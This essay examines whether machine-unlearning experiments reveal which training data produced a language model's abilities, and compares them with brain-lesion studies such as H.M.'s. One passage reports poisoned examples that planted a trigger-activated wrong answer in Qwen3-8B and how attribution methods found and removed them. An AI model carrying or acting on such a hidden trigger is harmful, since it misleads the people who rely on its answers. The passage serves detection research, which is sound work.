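# What forgetting experiments can and cannot reveal about the origins of model behaviour

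## Unlearning, brain lesions and the question of origins

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data. Researchers developed it mainly to remove private or copyrighted material from models without retraining them from scratch. In some experiments, they also make a model forget a body of text, see which abilities get worse, and conclude that those abilities came from the text. Neurologists have reasoned similarly about damaged brains since the 19th century and have learned much about how this reasoning can go wrong.

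In *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment of this kind on Meta's language model Llama-2-7B. They trained the model to predict Wikipedia's mathematics articles badly, and gave it refresher training on other text whenever its performance there slipped. They measured the result in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among five equally likely continuations. Perplexity rose from 5.60 to 28.14 on the mathematics articles, from 5.48 to 10.64 on physics, from 5.47 to 7.75 on chemistry, and only from 4.69 to 5.08 on law.

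The researchers took this pattern as a sign that their method was precise, since physics leans on mathematics and law mostly does not. That reading is a little generous, because they describe history and psychology as unaffected even though perplexity rose by 12 percent on history and 15 percent on psychology, compared with 21 percent on economics, which they count as affected. They then unlearned 48 datasets, one at a time, and tested the resulting models on 31 benchmarks. They used the drops in performance to infer where the model's abilities came from, concluding, for instance, that good mathematical text is key to learning mathematics and that computer code helps a model understand ordinary prose. Unlearning books hurt 16 capabilities by more than the average, so they suggested that books may be a foundation for many abilities.

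Each of these conclusions is an inference from what the model lost to where the model got it. Judging that inference requires knowing what unlearning does to a model.

### How a model learns and unlearns

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers. Llama-2-7B has about seven billion of them. Training starts with weights that produce nonsense and gradually improves them. The model predicts the next token in a piece of real text, and a formula called the loss scores the prediction. The loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and one in twenty gives 3.0. Perplexity puts the loss on another scale by raising *e* to the average loss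 over many tokens.

The training program then computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. It repeats this with the next batch of text, a process called gradient descent. Every batch adjusts the same weights, on top of all the earlier adjustments, so no document has a storage place of its own that someone could open and delete.

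Unlearning works with two collections of text. The forget set holds the examples that a researcher uses to make the model forget, and the retain set holds examples that are there to keep everything else in place. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give an objective that covers most methods based on optimization. Leaving aside an optional term that keeps the new weights close to the old ones, it comes to

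$$J(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights, $L_{\text{retain}}$ is the ordinary loss on the retain set, $L_{\text{forget}}$ is a quantity that falls as the model forgets, and $\lambda$ sets how much the retain set counts. The unlearning program searches for weights that make $J$ small. A large $\lambda$ protects the rest of the model but usually weakens forgetting.

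The simplest choice for $L_{\text{forget}}$ is the ordinary loss on the forget set with a minus sign in front. To minimise it is to make the model's predictions of the forget set as bad as possible, so the program climbs where training descended. This is gradient ascent. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, write one step of it as

$$\theta_i = \theta_{i-1} + \eta_i \nabla_\theta L(z_i, \theta_{i-1})$$

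where $z_i$ is a batch from the forget set, $\nabla_\theta L$ is the gradient of the loss on that batch and $\eta_i$ is the size of the step. Ordinary training has a minus sign in place of the plus. Their method, UnTrac, unlearns one training dataset in this way and then measures how far the loss has changed on a separate test, such as a collection of toxic sentences. If the model has become much worse at predicting the toxic sentences, UnTrac counts the dataset as an influential source of them.

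The same idea works in reverse. Isonuma and Titov tried unlearning the test sentences and then checking which training datasets the loss had risen on, which takes a single run however many datasets there are. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) applies the reversed method to diffusion models, which generate their outputs by removing noise step by step. The model unlearns one generated item while continuing to train on its training data, on the assumption that it will get worse at the examples that contributed to the item.

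Gradient ascent does not retrace the path of training, although it resembles training run backwards. During training, the mathematics articles were mixed with a great deal of other text, and the model processed them with weights it no longer has. Ascent starts from the finished model and raises the loss on every token in the forget set, including ordinary words. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 180 papers in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* and report that simple methods of this sort often harm a model's general ability, because a large share of the tokens is unrelated to the target knowledge. Most methods therefore add a retain term to preserve that ability.

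Ascent has no natural stopping point either, because the loss has no upper limit. Zhao and colleagues stopped when the model predicted the mathematics articles as badly as the original model had predicted a version of them cut into pieces and shuffled. But a model that had never seen Wikipedia's mathematics pages would still have encountered English grammar and plenty of mathematics elsewhere, so it would presumably predict those pages much better than scrambled text. If so, the procedure removed more than the model had learned from the articles.

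The forget set may also differ from the model's actual training data. Zhao and colleagues drew their texts from RedPajama, a public replica of the corpus used to train the original Llama, and they acknowledge that it may not contain all of the training data. More generally, as Xu and colleagues point out, facts and abilities can derive from records that nobody has identified, and a forget set chosen for convenience can leave out some of those records.

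### Lesions and patient H.M.

In neurology, a lesion is an area of damaged tissue. Researchers establish what a person with damage to a certain brain region can no longer do, and infer that the region is involved in that ability in healthy people. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018) credits the pioneering work to Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke, who studied language loss in the 19th century. One of the most famous later examples is the patient H.M.

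H.M. (Henry Molaison) had epilepsy that left him unable to work. On September 1, 1953, the surgeon William Scoville, hoping to reduce his seizures, removed tissue from the inner side of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. The removal extended 8 cm back from the tips of the lobes. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reports that at an examination in April 1955 he gave the date as March 1953. He also denied that anyone had spoken to him, though he had been talking to another doctor just before he came into the room. He could not learn his family's new address, but he remembered the old one perfectly. His IQ was 112, up from 104 before the operation, while his memory quotient (a test score with an average of 100) was 67. He could also still learn new motor skills, as *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss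 of Autobiographical Memory* notes in reviewing his case.

One patient would have been weak evidence, but Scoville and Milner also examined nine others, most of whom had lost less tissue. A woman who had lost only the front part of the region, around the amygdala, had an excellent memory, and a woman with damage to one side of the brain had no lasting impairment. Memory was impaired in every patient whose operation had damaged the hippocampus and the neighbouring hippocampal gyrus on both sides. The impairment tended to be worse when the surgeon had removed more tissue, although one man with a removal of 5.5 cm was as impaired as H.M. These findings went against the view of many psychologists, who had followed Karl Lashley. His work, according to *A little history goes a long way*, suggested that memory depended more on how much cortex was damaged than on where the damage was.

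Lesions are attractive mainly because they give causal evidence. A brain scan can show that a region is active while someone remembers something, but not whether remembering needs that region. Joutsa, Lipsman and colleagues (2023), in *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy*, explain the limits of this causal evidence. If a lesion of a region impairs a function, damage there is enough to cause the deficit, but damage elsewhere may cause it too. Amnesia, for example, can also follow lesions outside the hippocampus. Genon and colleagues add that a lesion study is only half an experiment, because the patient may have had other troubles before the lesion and the brain adapts afterwards.

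Even the extent of the damage can be uncertain. Anatomists who examined H.M.'s brain after his death found that about half of the hippocampal tissue had survived the operation, along with an unexpected lesion in the prefrontal cortex.

### What the comparison gets right and wrong

In both lesion studies and unlearning experiments, researchers interfere with a working system, see an ability disappear, and attribute the ability to whatever they targeted. A lesion removes part of the mechanism, whereas unlearning targets the effects of past experience, which are scattered over weights that also support other abilities. H.M.'s operation gave good reason to think that forming new memories requires the hippocampal region, but it could not have shown which events in his life had taught him his trade. To learn that, one would want to compare him with a twin who had lived the same life without those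 events. A model can have such a twin, called the retraining reference, which is trained by the same recipe without the data in question.

In other respects models are far better subjects than patients. As Bell and Bultitude (2018) explain in *Methods matter*, researchers who work with patients cannot control where the damage falls, how far it spreads, or the patient's earlier life and health. They often begin testing days, weeks or years after the injury, when the brain may already have reorganised. Experiments on animals remove many of these limits, since the researcher chooses where and when to make the lesion and can test the animal repeatedly. Researchers can also copy a model, so Zhao and colleagues could begin each of their 48 experiments from an identical Llama-2-7B and compare every score with that of the undamaged original. By contrast, Scoville and Milner had a preoperative IQ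 for H.M. but report no preoperative memory quotient.

Researchers can retrain a small model without a particular dataset to check that dataset's influence, which they cannot do with a patient. Isonuma and Titov trained a model with 125 million weights on eight datasets, then retrained it without each dataset in turn to measure how much each one contributed to toxic, biased and untruthful text. The influence that UnTrac had estimated by unlearning correlated with the true influence at between 0.25 and 0.74, depending on the test and on the relative sizes of the datasets. The estimates were therefore informative, but far from a substitute for retraining. They also depended heavily on the technique. On toxic text, the correlation was 0.42 with Adam, a common optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, but −0.15 with plain gradient steps, a weak correlation in the wrong direction. Large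 models usually cannot be checked this way because, as Qiu and colleagues observe, retraining them costs too much and outsiders have no access to the proprietary data.

The same difficulty arises in neuroscience, where different ways of interfering with the same brain region can produce opposite results. Bell and Bultitude cite studies of the frontal eye fields, a region that helps control eye movements. Patients with permanent damage there were worse at holding back eye movements, but people were better at it when researchers briefly disrupted the region with magnetic pulses.

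### Where in the network, and from which data

It is easy to confuse the question of which weights or components in a network produce a behaviour with the question of which training data it came from. A lesion helps answer the first question, about location, and disabling single components of a model is quite close to lesion work. Unlearning is supposed to answer the second, about origin.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, show that explaining what a component does can be very different from explaining how it formed. They studied induction heads, small components of language models that continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text, an induction head makes B more likely when A comes up again. Earlier researchers had worked out where these heads sit and what they compute. Chen and colleagues investigated which training data had formed them. They estimated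 how much each training sample influenced the heads during the part of training when the heads appear. Then they trained four small models again, with 14 million to 160 million weights, and prevented the most influential samples, at most a tenth of the total, from changing the weights. The heads appeared later or grew more slowly. Blocking the same number of random samples made almost no difference.

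The influential samples contained a lot of repetition, much of it in XML and LaTeX, the markup languages of data files and scientific papers. Researchers could not have learned this from the location of the heads. The heads eventually became about as strong without these samples as with them, so the samples affected how soon the mechanism formed, while the ability to form it came from the corpus as a whole. The answer to "Which data produced this?" can therefore be different early in training than at the end.

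Researchers use unlearning to study a model's training data, but it works by changing the model's weights, so a result may reflect either where an ability came from or which weights it uses. Suppose a model can no longer add fractions after unlearning a set of cookery books. The recipes may have taught it fractions, in which case the failure is evidence about its training data. Or it may have learned fractions from school textbooks, and gradient ascent on the recipes disturbed weights that it also uses for arithmetic. The failure would then be evidence about which weights the two abilities share. An arithmetic test can't distinguish these explanations, because the model would get the same score either way.

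Four problems make such cases hard to tell apart. Unlearning can do nonspecific damage, harming the model in ways that the absence of the data would not. It can also cause suppression, in which the model stops expressing knowledge that is still in its weights. Compensation can hide a real contribution, because other parts of the network, or what the model learned from other data, may sustain a behaviour after the text that helped form it has been unlearned. Finally, researchers can read too much into a dissociation, in which an intervention impairs one behaviour and spares another, because the impaired behaviour may only have been more fragile.

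## What it means for behaviour to come from particular data

Researchers usually say that a model's ability with fractions came from the recipes to the extent that the model would have been worse at fractions if its developers had trained it without the recipes. An unlearning experiment gives the wrong answer if its result differs from what this comparison would show.

In symbols, $D$ is all of the training data, $F$ is the part in question and $D \setminus F$ is everything else. $B$ is a number that measures the behaviour, such as accuracy on a fractions test. The origin effect of $F$ is

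$$B(\text{retrained without } F) - B(\text{original})$$

If the original model answers 80 percent of the questions correctly and the retraining reference answers 65 percent, the origin effect is −15 percentage points.

In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) define unlearning through this comparison. Training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights, so the same recipe and data can produce slightly different models. Unlearning is exact if the unlearned models follow the same distribution as models retrained on $D \setminus F$. It is approximate if a chosen distance between the two distributions, measured on the weights or on the models' behaviour, stays below a tolerance. Under this definition, a bad score on questions about $F$ does not prove that unlearning succeeded, because a retrained model might do well on them.

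### One drop, several explanations

An unlearning experiment measures how far the unlearned model differs from the original. The retraining reference usually doesn't exist, but its score can still go into the calculation, because adding a number and subtracting it again changes nothing:

$$\underbrace{B(\text{unlearned}) - B(\text{original})}_{\text{observed change}} = \underbrace{B(\text{retrained without } F) - B(\text{original})}_{\text{origin effect}} + \underbrace{B(\text{unlearned}) - B(\text{retrained without } F)}_{\text{method error}}$$

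This is true of every unlearning method and every behaviour. The trouble is that the experiment supplies only the left-hand side, and any number of pairs add up to it. Suppose that the original model scores 80 percent on a test and the unlearned model scores 50 percent:

| Score of the retraining reference | Origin effect | Method error | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −30 | 0 | The whole drop reflects the absence of $F$ |
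| 65% | −15 | −15 | Half of the drop comes from the procedure |
| 80% | 0 | −30 | $F$ contributed nothing |
| 90% | +10 | −40 | $F$ was holding the model back |
| 30% | −50 | +20 | Unlearning left part of $F$'s contribution in place |

A researcher who attributes the whole drop to the forgotten data assumes that the reference would also score 50 percent. The drop is not evidence for this, since it would be just as large if the reference scored 80 percent.

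An experiment that finds no change is equally ambiguous. If the original and unlearned models both score 80 percent and the reference would score 60, then $F$ contributed 20 points and the procedure removed none of them.

Even a method error of zero can be accidental, because two flaws in the unlearning can cancel out. Suppose unlearning harms the model's general grasp of language, which lowers its score by 20 points, but also leaves behind some knowledge from $F$, which raises it by 20 points. The unlearned model then matches the reference on this test, but it would probably differ from it on others.

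Developers can build models that avoid the problem. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) describes image models made of separable components. When developers withdraw a data source and recombine the remaining components, they get exactly the model they would have got by rebuilding without that source, so the method error is zero. This works only if no shared part has learned from all the sources. For example, if a selector trained on every source decides how much each component counts, a withdrawn source still affects the selector. Ordinary language models are not made of separable components like these.

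### What "without F" can mean

Even with unlimited computing power, a researcher would have to decide what it means to train a model without $F$. Isonuma and Titov faced this choice when they retrained their small language model without each of its eight datasets in turn. In one of their set-ups, the datasets contained between 16,000 and 96,000 text sequences each and 320,000 in total, which the model processed in 40,000 steps of eight sequences. Suppose that training without a dataset means going through all the others once. Training then ends after 28,000 steps without the largest dataset, a collection of web pages called Pile-CC, but after 38,000 steps without Wikipedia, one of the smallest. This definition makes large datasets look more influential, partly because a model that trains for less time is worse at most things.

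Isonuma and Titov therefore kept the number of steps at 40,000. But a model trained for 40,000 steps without Pile-CC goes through the remaining text about 1.4 times on average, so its behaviour reflects that repetition as well as the absence of the web pages. Both definitions are valid. A developer asking what would have happened if a publisher had refused to license its books might want the shorter training run, while one deciding which kinds of text to include under a fixed computing budget would want the run of equal length. The choice can change both the origin effect and the method error of the same unlearned model.

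When a model is trained in several stages, its behaviour can also be attributed to a whole stage. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) estimates the effect of a stage, then checks the estimate by returning to the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from just before it, skipping that stage, and continuing with the next one on the same data and settings. The resulting model lacks what it would have learned in the skipped stage, but keeps what it learned about the same subject in earlier stages.

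Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, propose that a claim about the influence of data is complete only when it specifies the measured behaviour, the change to the data, and the training process that produces a new model from the changed data. They showed why this matters with a classifier of clothing images that was simple enough to allow exact calculations. Ranking training examples by the effect of removing them gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving them more weight, although both are reasonable tests of influence. Two attribution methods that disagree may therefore both be accurate, because they may be measuring different kinds of influence.

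The choice of which behaviour to measure can matter as much as the choice of intervention. Li and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-8B on science questions, including some poisoned examples that taught it to give a wrong answer whenever a trigger appeared in a certain context. They then looked for these examples with TracIn, a method that estimates how much each training example changed a measured behaviour during training. When they measured the model's loss on its entire response, TracIn scored 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random picking got 0.11. When they measured only how strongly the model preferred the wrong answer, it scored 0.87. The entire response contains many words of explanation, which presumably obscured the effect on the answer itself. Removing the tenth of examples ranked highest by the narrower measure cut the trigger's success rate from 81 percent to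 about 5 percent.

Many unlearning experiments involve a similar unstated choice. "The model's mathematics came from these articles" might refer to its perplexity on mathematical prose, its accuracy on word problems or its ability to write proofs, and each has its own origin effect.

### UnTrac, step by step

Isonuma and Titov retrained their model, so their results with UnTrac, their unlearning method, give an idea of how close unlearning can come to the origin effect. The model was OPT-125M, which is tiny by current standards.

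For each dataset, they started from the finished model and took one step of gradient ascent on each of 10,000 random sequences. They estimated the dataset's influence from the rise in loss on three collections of undesirable text: toxic sentences about minorities (ToxiGen), sentences that link occupations to genders (WinoBias) and false answers to questions (TruthfulQA). They compared these estimates with the true influences from retraining. Because eight datasets are very few for a correlation, they calculated a separate correlation for each of several parts of each test and averaged the results.

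When the datasets were equally large, UnTrac's correlation was 0.42 for ToxiGen, 0.74 for WinoBias and 0.31 for TruthfulQA. With datasets of different sizes, it was 0.40, 0.52 and 0.25. UnTrac beat most of the older methods, but TracIn did better on TruthfulQA with equal datasets, reaching 0.59.

A little calculus shows what gradient ascent is measuring. One small, plain step of size $\eta$ on a batch $z$ changes the loss on a test text $z'$ by approximately

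$$\Delta L(z') \approx \eta \, \nabla L(z) \cdot \nabla L(z')$$

The dot product is positive if the two gradients point in similar directions, so a small step of ascent that makes the model worse at $z$ also makes it worse at $z'$. Swapping the two texts gives the same number, but origins are not symmetrical. A dataset can be the source of a model's toxic sentences, but test sentences that the model never trained on cannot be the source of anything it does. Every text also has a gradient, whether or not it was in the training data. A step of ascent therefore measures how far two texts depend on the same weights in the finished model. The only way to find out whether this has anything to do with the model's history is to compare the results with retrained models.

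Taking many steps with a more elaborate optimizer departs from this formula, and Isonuma and Titov found that it works much better than a single step. The choice of optimizer also mattered a great deal. On ToxiGen, two other optimizers that adapt the step size for each weight did nearly as well as Adam, but plain gradient steps gave a negative correlation, and adding momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps, made it more negative (−0.24). Isonuma and Titov could see this only because they had the retrained models, not from the unlearned models alone. They used the ToxiGen results to choose the settings for all their experiments, so the figures for WinoBias and TruthfulQA are a fairer test of the method than the one for ToxiGen. Someone who applies UnTrac to a model that is too large to retrain has to assume that the same settings still work.

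A correlation also doesn't detect some kinds of error in a method's estimates. If the true influences of three datasets are 1, 2 and 3 and the estimates are 11, 12 and 13, the correlation is perfect even though every estimate is too high by 10. UnTrac's results therefore support statements such as "these web pages contributed more to the toxic text than those news articles did", but they don't show how much of the toxicity would have disappeared without the web pages.

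### Aiming at the retraining reference

Gradient ascent trains the model to do badly on $F$, but a model that had never seen $F$ would not necessarily do especially badly on it. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a forget loss that moves the model toward the retraining reference. The paper studies diffusion models and removes whole groups of images, because the effect of a group is not simply the sum of the effects of its images.

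Murata and colleagues' first model was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. To unlearn cats, GUDA gives the model a noisy picture of a cat and trains it to remove the noise as if a picture from one of the other nine classes were underneath. Each of those pictures is weighted in proportion to the probability that the noisy image came from it. In its full form, this forget loss is equivalent on average to training on the other nine classes alone, but Murata and colleagues used an approximation that takes less compute and considers only the nearest pictures. A second loss keeps the model's predictions for the other classes close to those of the original.

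They then generated 2,048 images with the original model and looked for the class that had contributed most to each one by comparing how well the original and unlearned models accounted for the image, measured by a lower bound on its log probability. They also retrained the model ten times, leaving out a different class each time, and made the same comparison. GUDA picked the same top class as retraining for 72.7 percent of the images, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing, and took about two hours instead of 208.

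With a different forget loss, from a method for erasing concepts from image models, agreement fell to 61.9 percent. Murata and colleagues achieved 66.2 percent without any unlearning, by measuring which class looked most similar to the generated image. The model, the images and the retraining references were the same for both forget losses, so an attribution can depend heavily on the unlearning method. Even the better forget loss was accurate mostly at the top of the ranking, and its rank correlation with retraining over all ten classes was only 0.27.

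In a harder test, Murata and colleagues trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 further on pictures in 60 styles, then tried to find which of 16 styles had most influenced each of 320 generated images. GUDA picked the same style as retraining for 45.6 percent of the images, compared with 33.8 percent for visual similarity. Retraining here meant repeating only the additional training, without one style, from the same pretrained model. If that pretrained model had already seen thousands of sketches on the internet, they remained part of every retrained model's training data. The experiment can therefore show what the additional sketches contributed, but not where the model learned to sketch.

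### Unlearning the output instead of the data

UnTrac-Inv reverses UnTrac by unlearning the test text. It relies on the symmetry in the formula above, which holds best for a few steps on large batches. Isonuma and Titov took five steps on batches of 256 test examples. With datasets of equal size, the correlations with retraining were 0.37 for ToxiGen, 0.81 for WinoBias and 0.58 for TruthfulQA, so UnTrac-Inv beat UnTrac on two of the three tests. But with datasets of different sizes, the WinoBias correlation fell to 0.28.

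For image models, researchers call the reversed procedure mirrored unlearning. The inference is even more indirect than usual. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* acknowledges that when a model gets worse at a training image after unlearning a generated one, this does not establish that the training image caused the generated one. The case for the method rests on an observed correlation between the effects of unlearning in the two directions.

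That paper tested the correlation by retraining. The researchers found the 2 percent of the training data that scored highest for each of 20 generated images and removed it all, up to 40 percent of the data in total. They then trained a new model from scratch on the rest and generated the images again from the same random starting noise. Diffusion models normally produce very similar pictures from the same noise, even after a random 40 percent of the data is removed. If the new pictures differ more than they do after random removal, the attribution method has found important data. On a scale where 0.5 means no better than random removal and 1 is perfect, the paper's own method, MUCS, scored 0.90 on CIFAR-10, 0.84 on paintings and 0.76 on captioned photographs. Two earlier mirrored methods scored only 0.54 and 0.55 on CIFAR-10.

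One of these two earlier methods also did badly in Murata and colleagues' test of artistic styles. It found the right style for 4.7 percent of the images, while picking one of the 16 styles at random would be right about 6 percent of the time.

MUCS differs from its predecessors partly in how it limits unlearning. It keeps training on the original data and stops once the model is nearly as bad at the generated image as a model with random weights. Measurement mattered even more. Performance on the photographs fell by 19 percent when the researchers stopped using identical random noise to compare the models before and after unlearning. Some failures of unlearning as a research tool may therefore have little to do with forgetting and instead occur because the noise hides a small change in the model.

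### Content, groups of data and documents

Statements about where a behaviour came from vary a good deal in strength. Take a model that can answer questions about Harry Potter. One might claim, in rising order of ambition:

- The behaviour depends on this content. The model uses knowledge of the Harry Potter stories to answer the questions.
- The behaviour would be absent without this group of data. If the training data had contained no text about Harry Potter, the model could not answer.
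- These documents caused the behaviour. The model learned the answers from its copies of the novels, for instance, and not from encyclopedia articles, reviews or fan fiction.

Unlearning can support the claim about content if it leaves unrelated abilities intact. It does not establish that the forget set is the source, even if that set consists of the novels themselves. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best reason for not drawing that further conclusion.

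To save the labour of collecting forget sets, Zhu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write textbooks on a subject, given only its name. The model divided the subject into 10 areas and listed 20 topics in each area for each of four levels of reader, from elementary school to PhD. It then wrote five chapters on each of the 800 topics. Zhu and colleagues split the chapters into sentences and kept the 20,000 longest as a forget set. For comparison, they used excerpts from the Harry Potter novels and expert-curated texts on biosecurity and cybersecurity from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

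The generated textbooks often worked as well as the genuine material, and for Harry Potter they tended to work better. Llama-3-8B originally answered 76 percent of four-option multiple-choice questions about Harry Potter correctly. An unlearning method called RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activity on the forget set, reduced this to 37 percent with excerpts from the novels and to 26 percent with the textbooks, which is about chance. The excerpts also did far more collateral harm, cutting the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 75 to 21 percent, while the textbooks cut it only to 73 percent. On biosecurity, RMU cut Mistral-7B's accuracy from 68 to 31 percent with either the textbooks or the expert-curated texts, but with Llama-3-8B the expert-curated texts worked much better.

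Neither model had trained on these textbooks. Zhu and colleagues even had Mistral-7B write its own textbooks and then used them to make it forget, and these worked at least as well as the ones GPT-4o-mini wrote. A model's knowledge cannot come from text it wrote after training, so successful forgetting does not show that the forget set was the source of the knowledge. A forget set works because it activates the relevant knowledge in the trained model, and a good summary may do that better than the original text.

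Using genuine training documents doesn't remove this difficulty. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) reports that unlearning a small random part of a forget set often works about as well as unlearning the whole. The finding held for two unlearning methods on four datasets of hazardous knowledge, books and news. If such a forget set were split at random into ten parts, unlearning any one of them separately might erase nearly all of the knowledge. If we measured what each part had taught the model by how much its unlearning erased, the contributions would add up to almost ten times the total.

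### What it takes to blame a document

Testing the claim about documents requires retraining the model without those documents but with everything else in place, including other texts on the same subject. This is necessary even when a model recites a passage word for word, because it may be able to do so without having seen an exact copy. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tested this with OLMo-2-1B, an open language model with public training data. The researchers collected 1,000 sequences that the model could complete verbatim, many of them from software licences and other boilerplate, and deleted every exact copy from the training data. A model trained on the remaining data could still complete more than 60 percent of them.

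Near-copies are one obvious explanation, since licences exist in many slightly different versions. But *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes a stricter experiment, in which some completions survived after researchers deleted all text that shared even short runs of words with the target sequences. For sequences like these, the exact copies did not cause the recitation, at least in the sense that it would have happened without them. The claim that licences as a group caused it may still be true, since a model that had never seen any licence would probably not recite one.

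The true effect of a single passage can be too small to detect by the end of training. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 copies of GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million weights, from scratch. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 sequences in a batch with a text that contained a 194-token passage. The passage differed between groups of models, and some models got no replacement. Models with the same random seed were bit-for-bit identical until that step, so any later difference between them had to come from the replaced text.

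Fifty steps after seeing a passage of prose, models predicted it better than models that had seen a different one. The advantage was about 0.04 in loss and appeared for all eight random seeds. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect it. They could reliably detect only differences above 0.025 for one passage and 0.079 for the other, so they may have missed a smaller effect. Still, the passage had taught the models something that gave them no measurable advantage once training was finished. Similarly, induction heads formed later without certain samples but eventually became about as strong.

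Leaving out one document can also understate its importance. Yang, Gu and Sun (2025), in *Integrated Influence*, point out that removing a training example takes away only the information that no other example supplies. In their illustration, a curve is fitted through a few points, and removing one leaves the curve unchanged because the neighbouring points hold it in place, even though those points together determine its shape there. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) notes that near-duplicates of a record can shrink the effect of including it. If a document's origin effect is zero, the model would have behaved the same without it, but may still have learned something from it.

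### Abilities that derive from the forgotten data

So far, the main worry has been that unlearning removes too much, but Yoon and colleagues' definition draws attention to the risk that it removes too little. They argue that AI researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", and that it should refer only to removing the influence of a precisely specified set of data. They would use another name for teaching a model to refuse questions or to give certain answers a low probability, though doing so may be useful for safety or copyright. For example, they classify gradient ascent as a form of output suppression because it doesn't generally produce a model like the retraining reference.

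Their strongest argument concerns what they call derived capabilities. Suppose a company trains its own model on worked mathematical solutions taken without permission from another firm's AI model, and its model becomes better at mathematics in general. Later the company has to make the model unlearn the solutions. It could train the model to fail on the original problems, which would satisfy many current tests. But if the model still solves new problems as well as before, and a model that had never seen the solutions could not, the solutions are still influencing it. To match the retraining reference, the model has to lose the general ability as well, however valuable it is.

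If an experiment uses a retain term and the retain set contains mathematics, the procedure preserves an ability that the retraining reference might lack. The origin effect could then be large and negative and the method error equally large and positive, leaving an observed change close to zero. A researcher who concluded from this that the model's mathematical ability must have come from other data would be relying on a result that the choice of retain set helped produce.

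Yoon and colleagues therefore want researchers to test unlearned models on new tasks that draw on the same ability, and to compare their scores with an explicit reference model's. Among the benchmarks they review, TOFU and MUSE include a retrained model, whereas WMDP and RWKU only check whether the model has stopped giving the right answers.

Retraining a large model for every experiment is too expensive, so Yoon and colleagues say that researchers should use the best substitute and state what it is. It might be a smaller model retrained without $F$, a rerun of only the training stage that contained $F$, or a checkpoint from before $F$ entered the training. Each substitute introduces an error equal to the difference between its score and that of the true reference. For example, a checkpoint from halfway through training lacks everything the model learned afterwards, so it would make $F$ look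 responsible for abilities that came from later text. A smaller model might be unable to solve the problems with or without $F$, and the comparison would then show no origin effect even if the large model had learned the skill entirely from $F$.

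## Damage that has nothing to do with the forgotten data

A brain injury can disturb regions that it did not damage, an effect the neurologist Constantin von Monakow called diaschisis. *Lesion-network mapping in task-dependent frequencies uncovers remote consequences of focal damage* (Chamanzar, Freud and colleagues, 2025) describes SM, a patient whose car accident at 18 left a lesion of about one cubic centimetre on the right side of his brain. He sees edges and colours normally but has great difficulty recognising objects. He could name only 61 percent of pictures of everyday objects, compared with 97 percent for healthy people. When researchers cut the pictures into four squares and shuffled them, he named 9 percent and healthy people named about 80 percent. With problems this severe, he seemed likely to have damage on both sides of the brain. Scans showed that the left side was intact,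 but the region there that mirrors the lesion responded abnormally when SM had to tell objects apart. It seemed normal when he only looked at objects.

Unlearning can likewise impair abilities that have nothing to do with the forgotten data. Nonspecific damage is a loss of performance that comes from the unlearning procedure and not from the absence of the data. It takes several forms:

- The model gets worse at everything, including ordinary prose.
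- It loses harmless knowledge that lies close to the forget set. After unlearning texts about dangerous viruses, for instance, it may no longer be able to explain what virology is.
- Its output changes. It may ignore the requested format, refuse harmless questions or write gibberish, even if it still has the knowledge.
- Intact parts of the network fail because they depend on parts that unlearning altered, as in diaschisis.

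### Silencing a brain region and destroying it

Neuroscientists often study a brain region by switching it off for an hour or two, which gives the rest of the brain no time to reorganise. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) showed that this brief inactivation can be more misleading than a permanent lesion.

Otchy and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, usually 700 milliseconds apart, for a drink of water. Each rat develops its own precise sequence of paw movements, and earlier experiments had shown that rats keep this skill after losing their motor cortex. The researchers injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the motor cortex of five trained rats, alternating with days of saline only. The muscimol severely disrupted the skill, although it directly affected a much smaller volume of tissue than the earlier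 lesions had destroyed. Two rats that received larger doses managed only a few single presses and earned no rewards. In five other rats, stimulating the motor cortex with light also disrupted the movements.

According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the team found the discrepancy by chance. Bence Ölveczky, who led the research, accidentally damaged part of one rat's motor cortex during an injection and decided to destroy that part completely with a toxin. Ten days later, without any practice in between, the rat could still press the lever correctly.

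The team then turned to zebra finches, whose brain circuits for song are much better understood. A region called Nif sends signals to another region, HVC, which controls the timing of the song. Five birds with permanent lesions of Nif started singing again two days after surgery, and their songs were much the same as before. But when Otchy and colleagues silenced Nif with muscimol in five other birds, the songs degraded within about 20 minutes and resembled the babbling of young finches. Injecting the same dose above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect on the song, so the drug had not caused the change by leaking into HVC.

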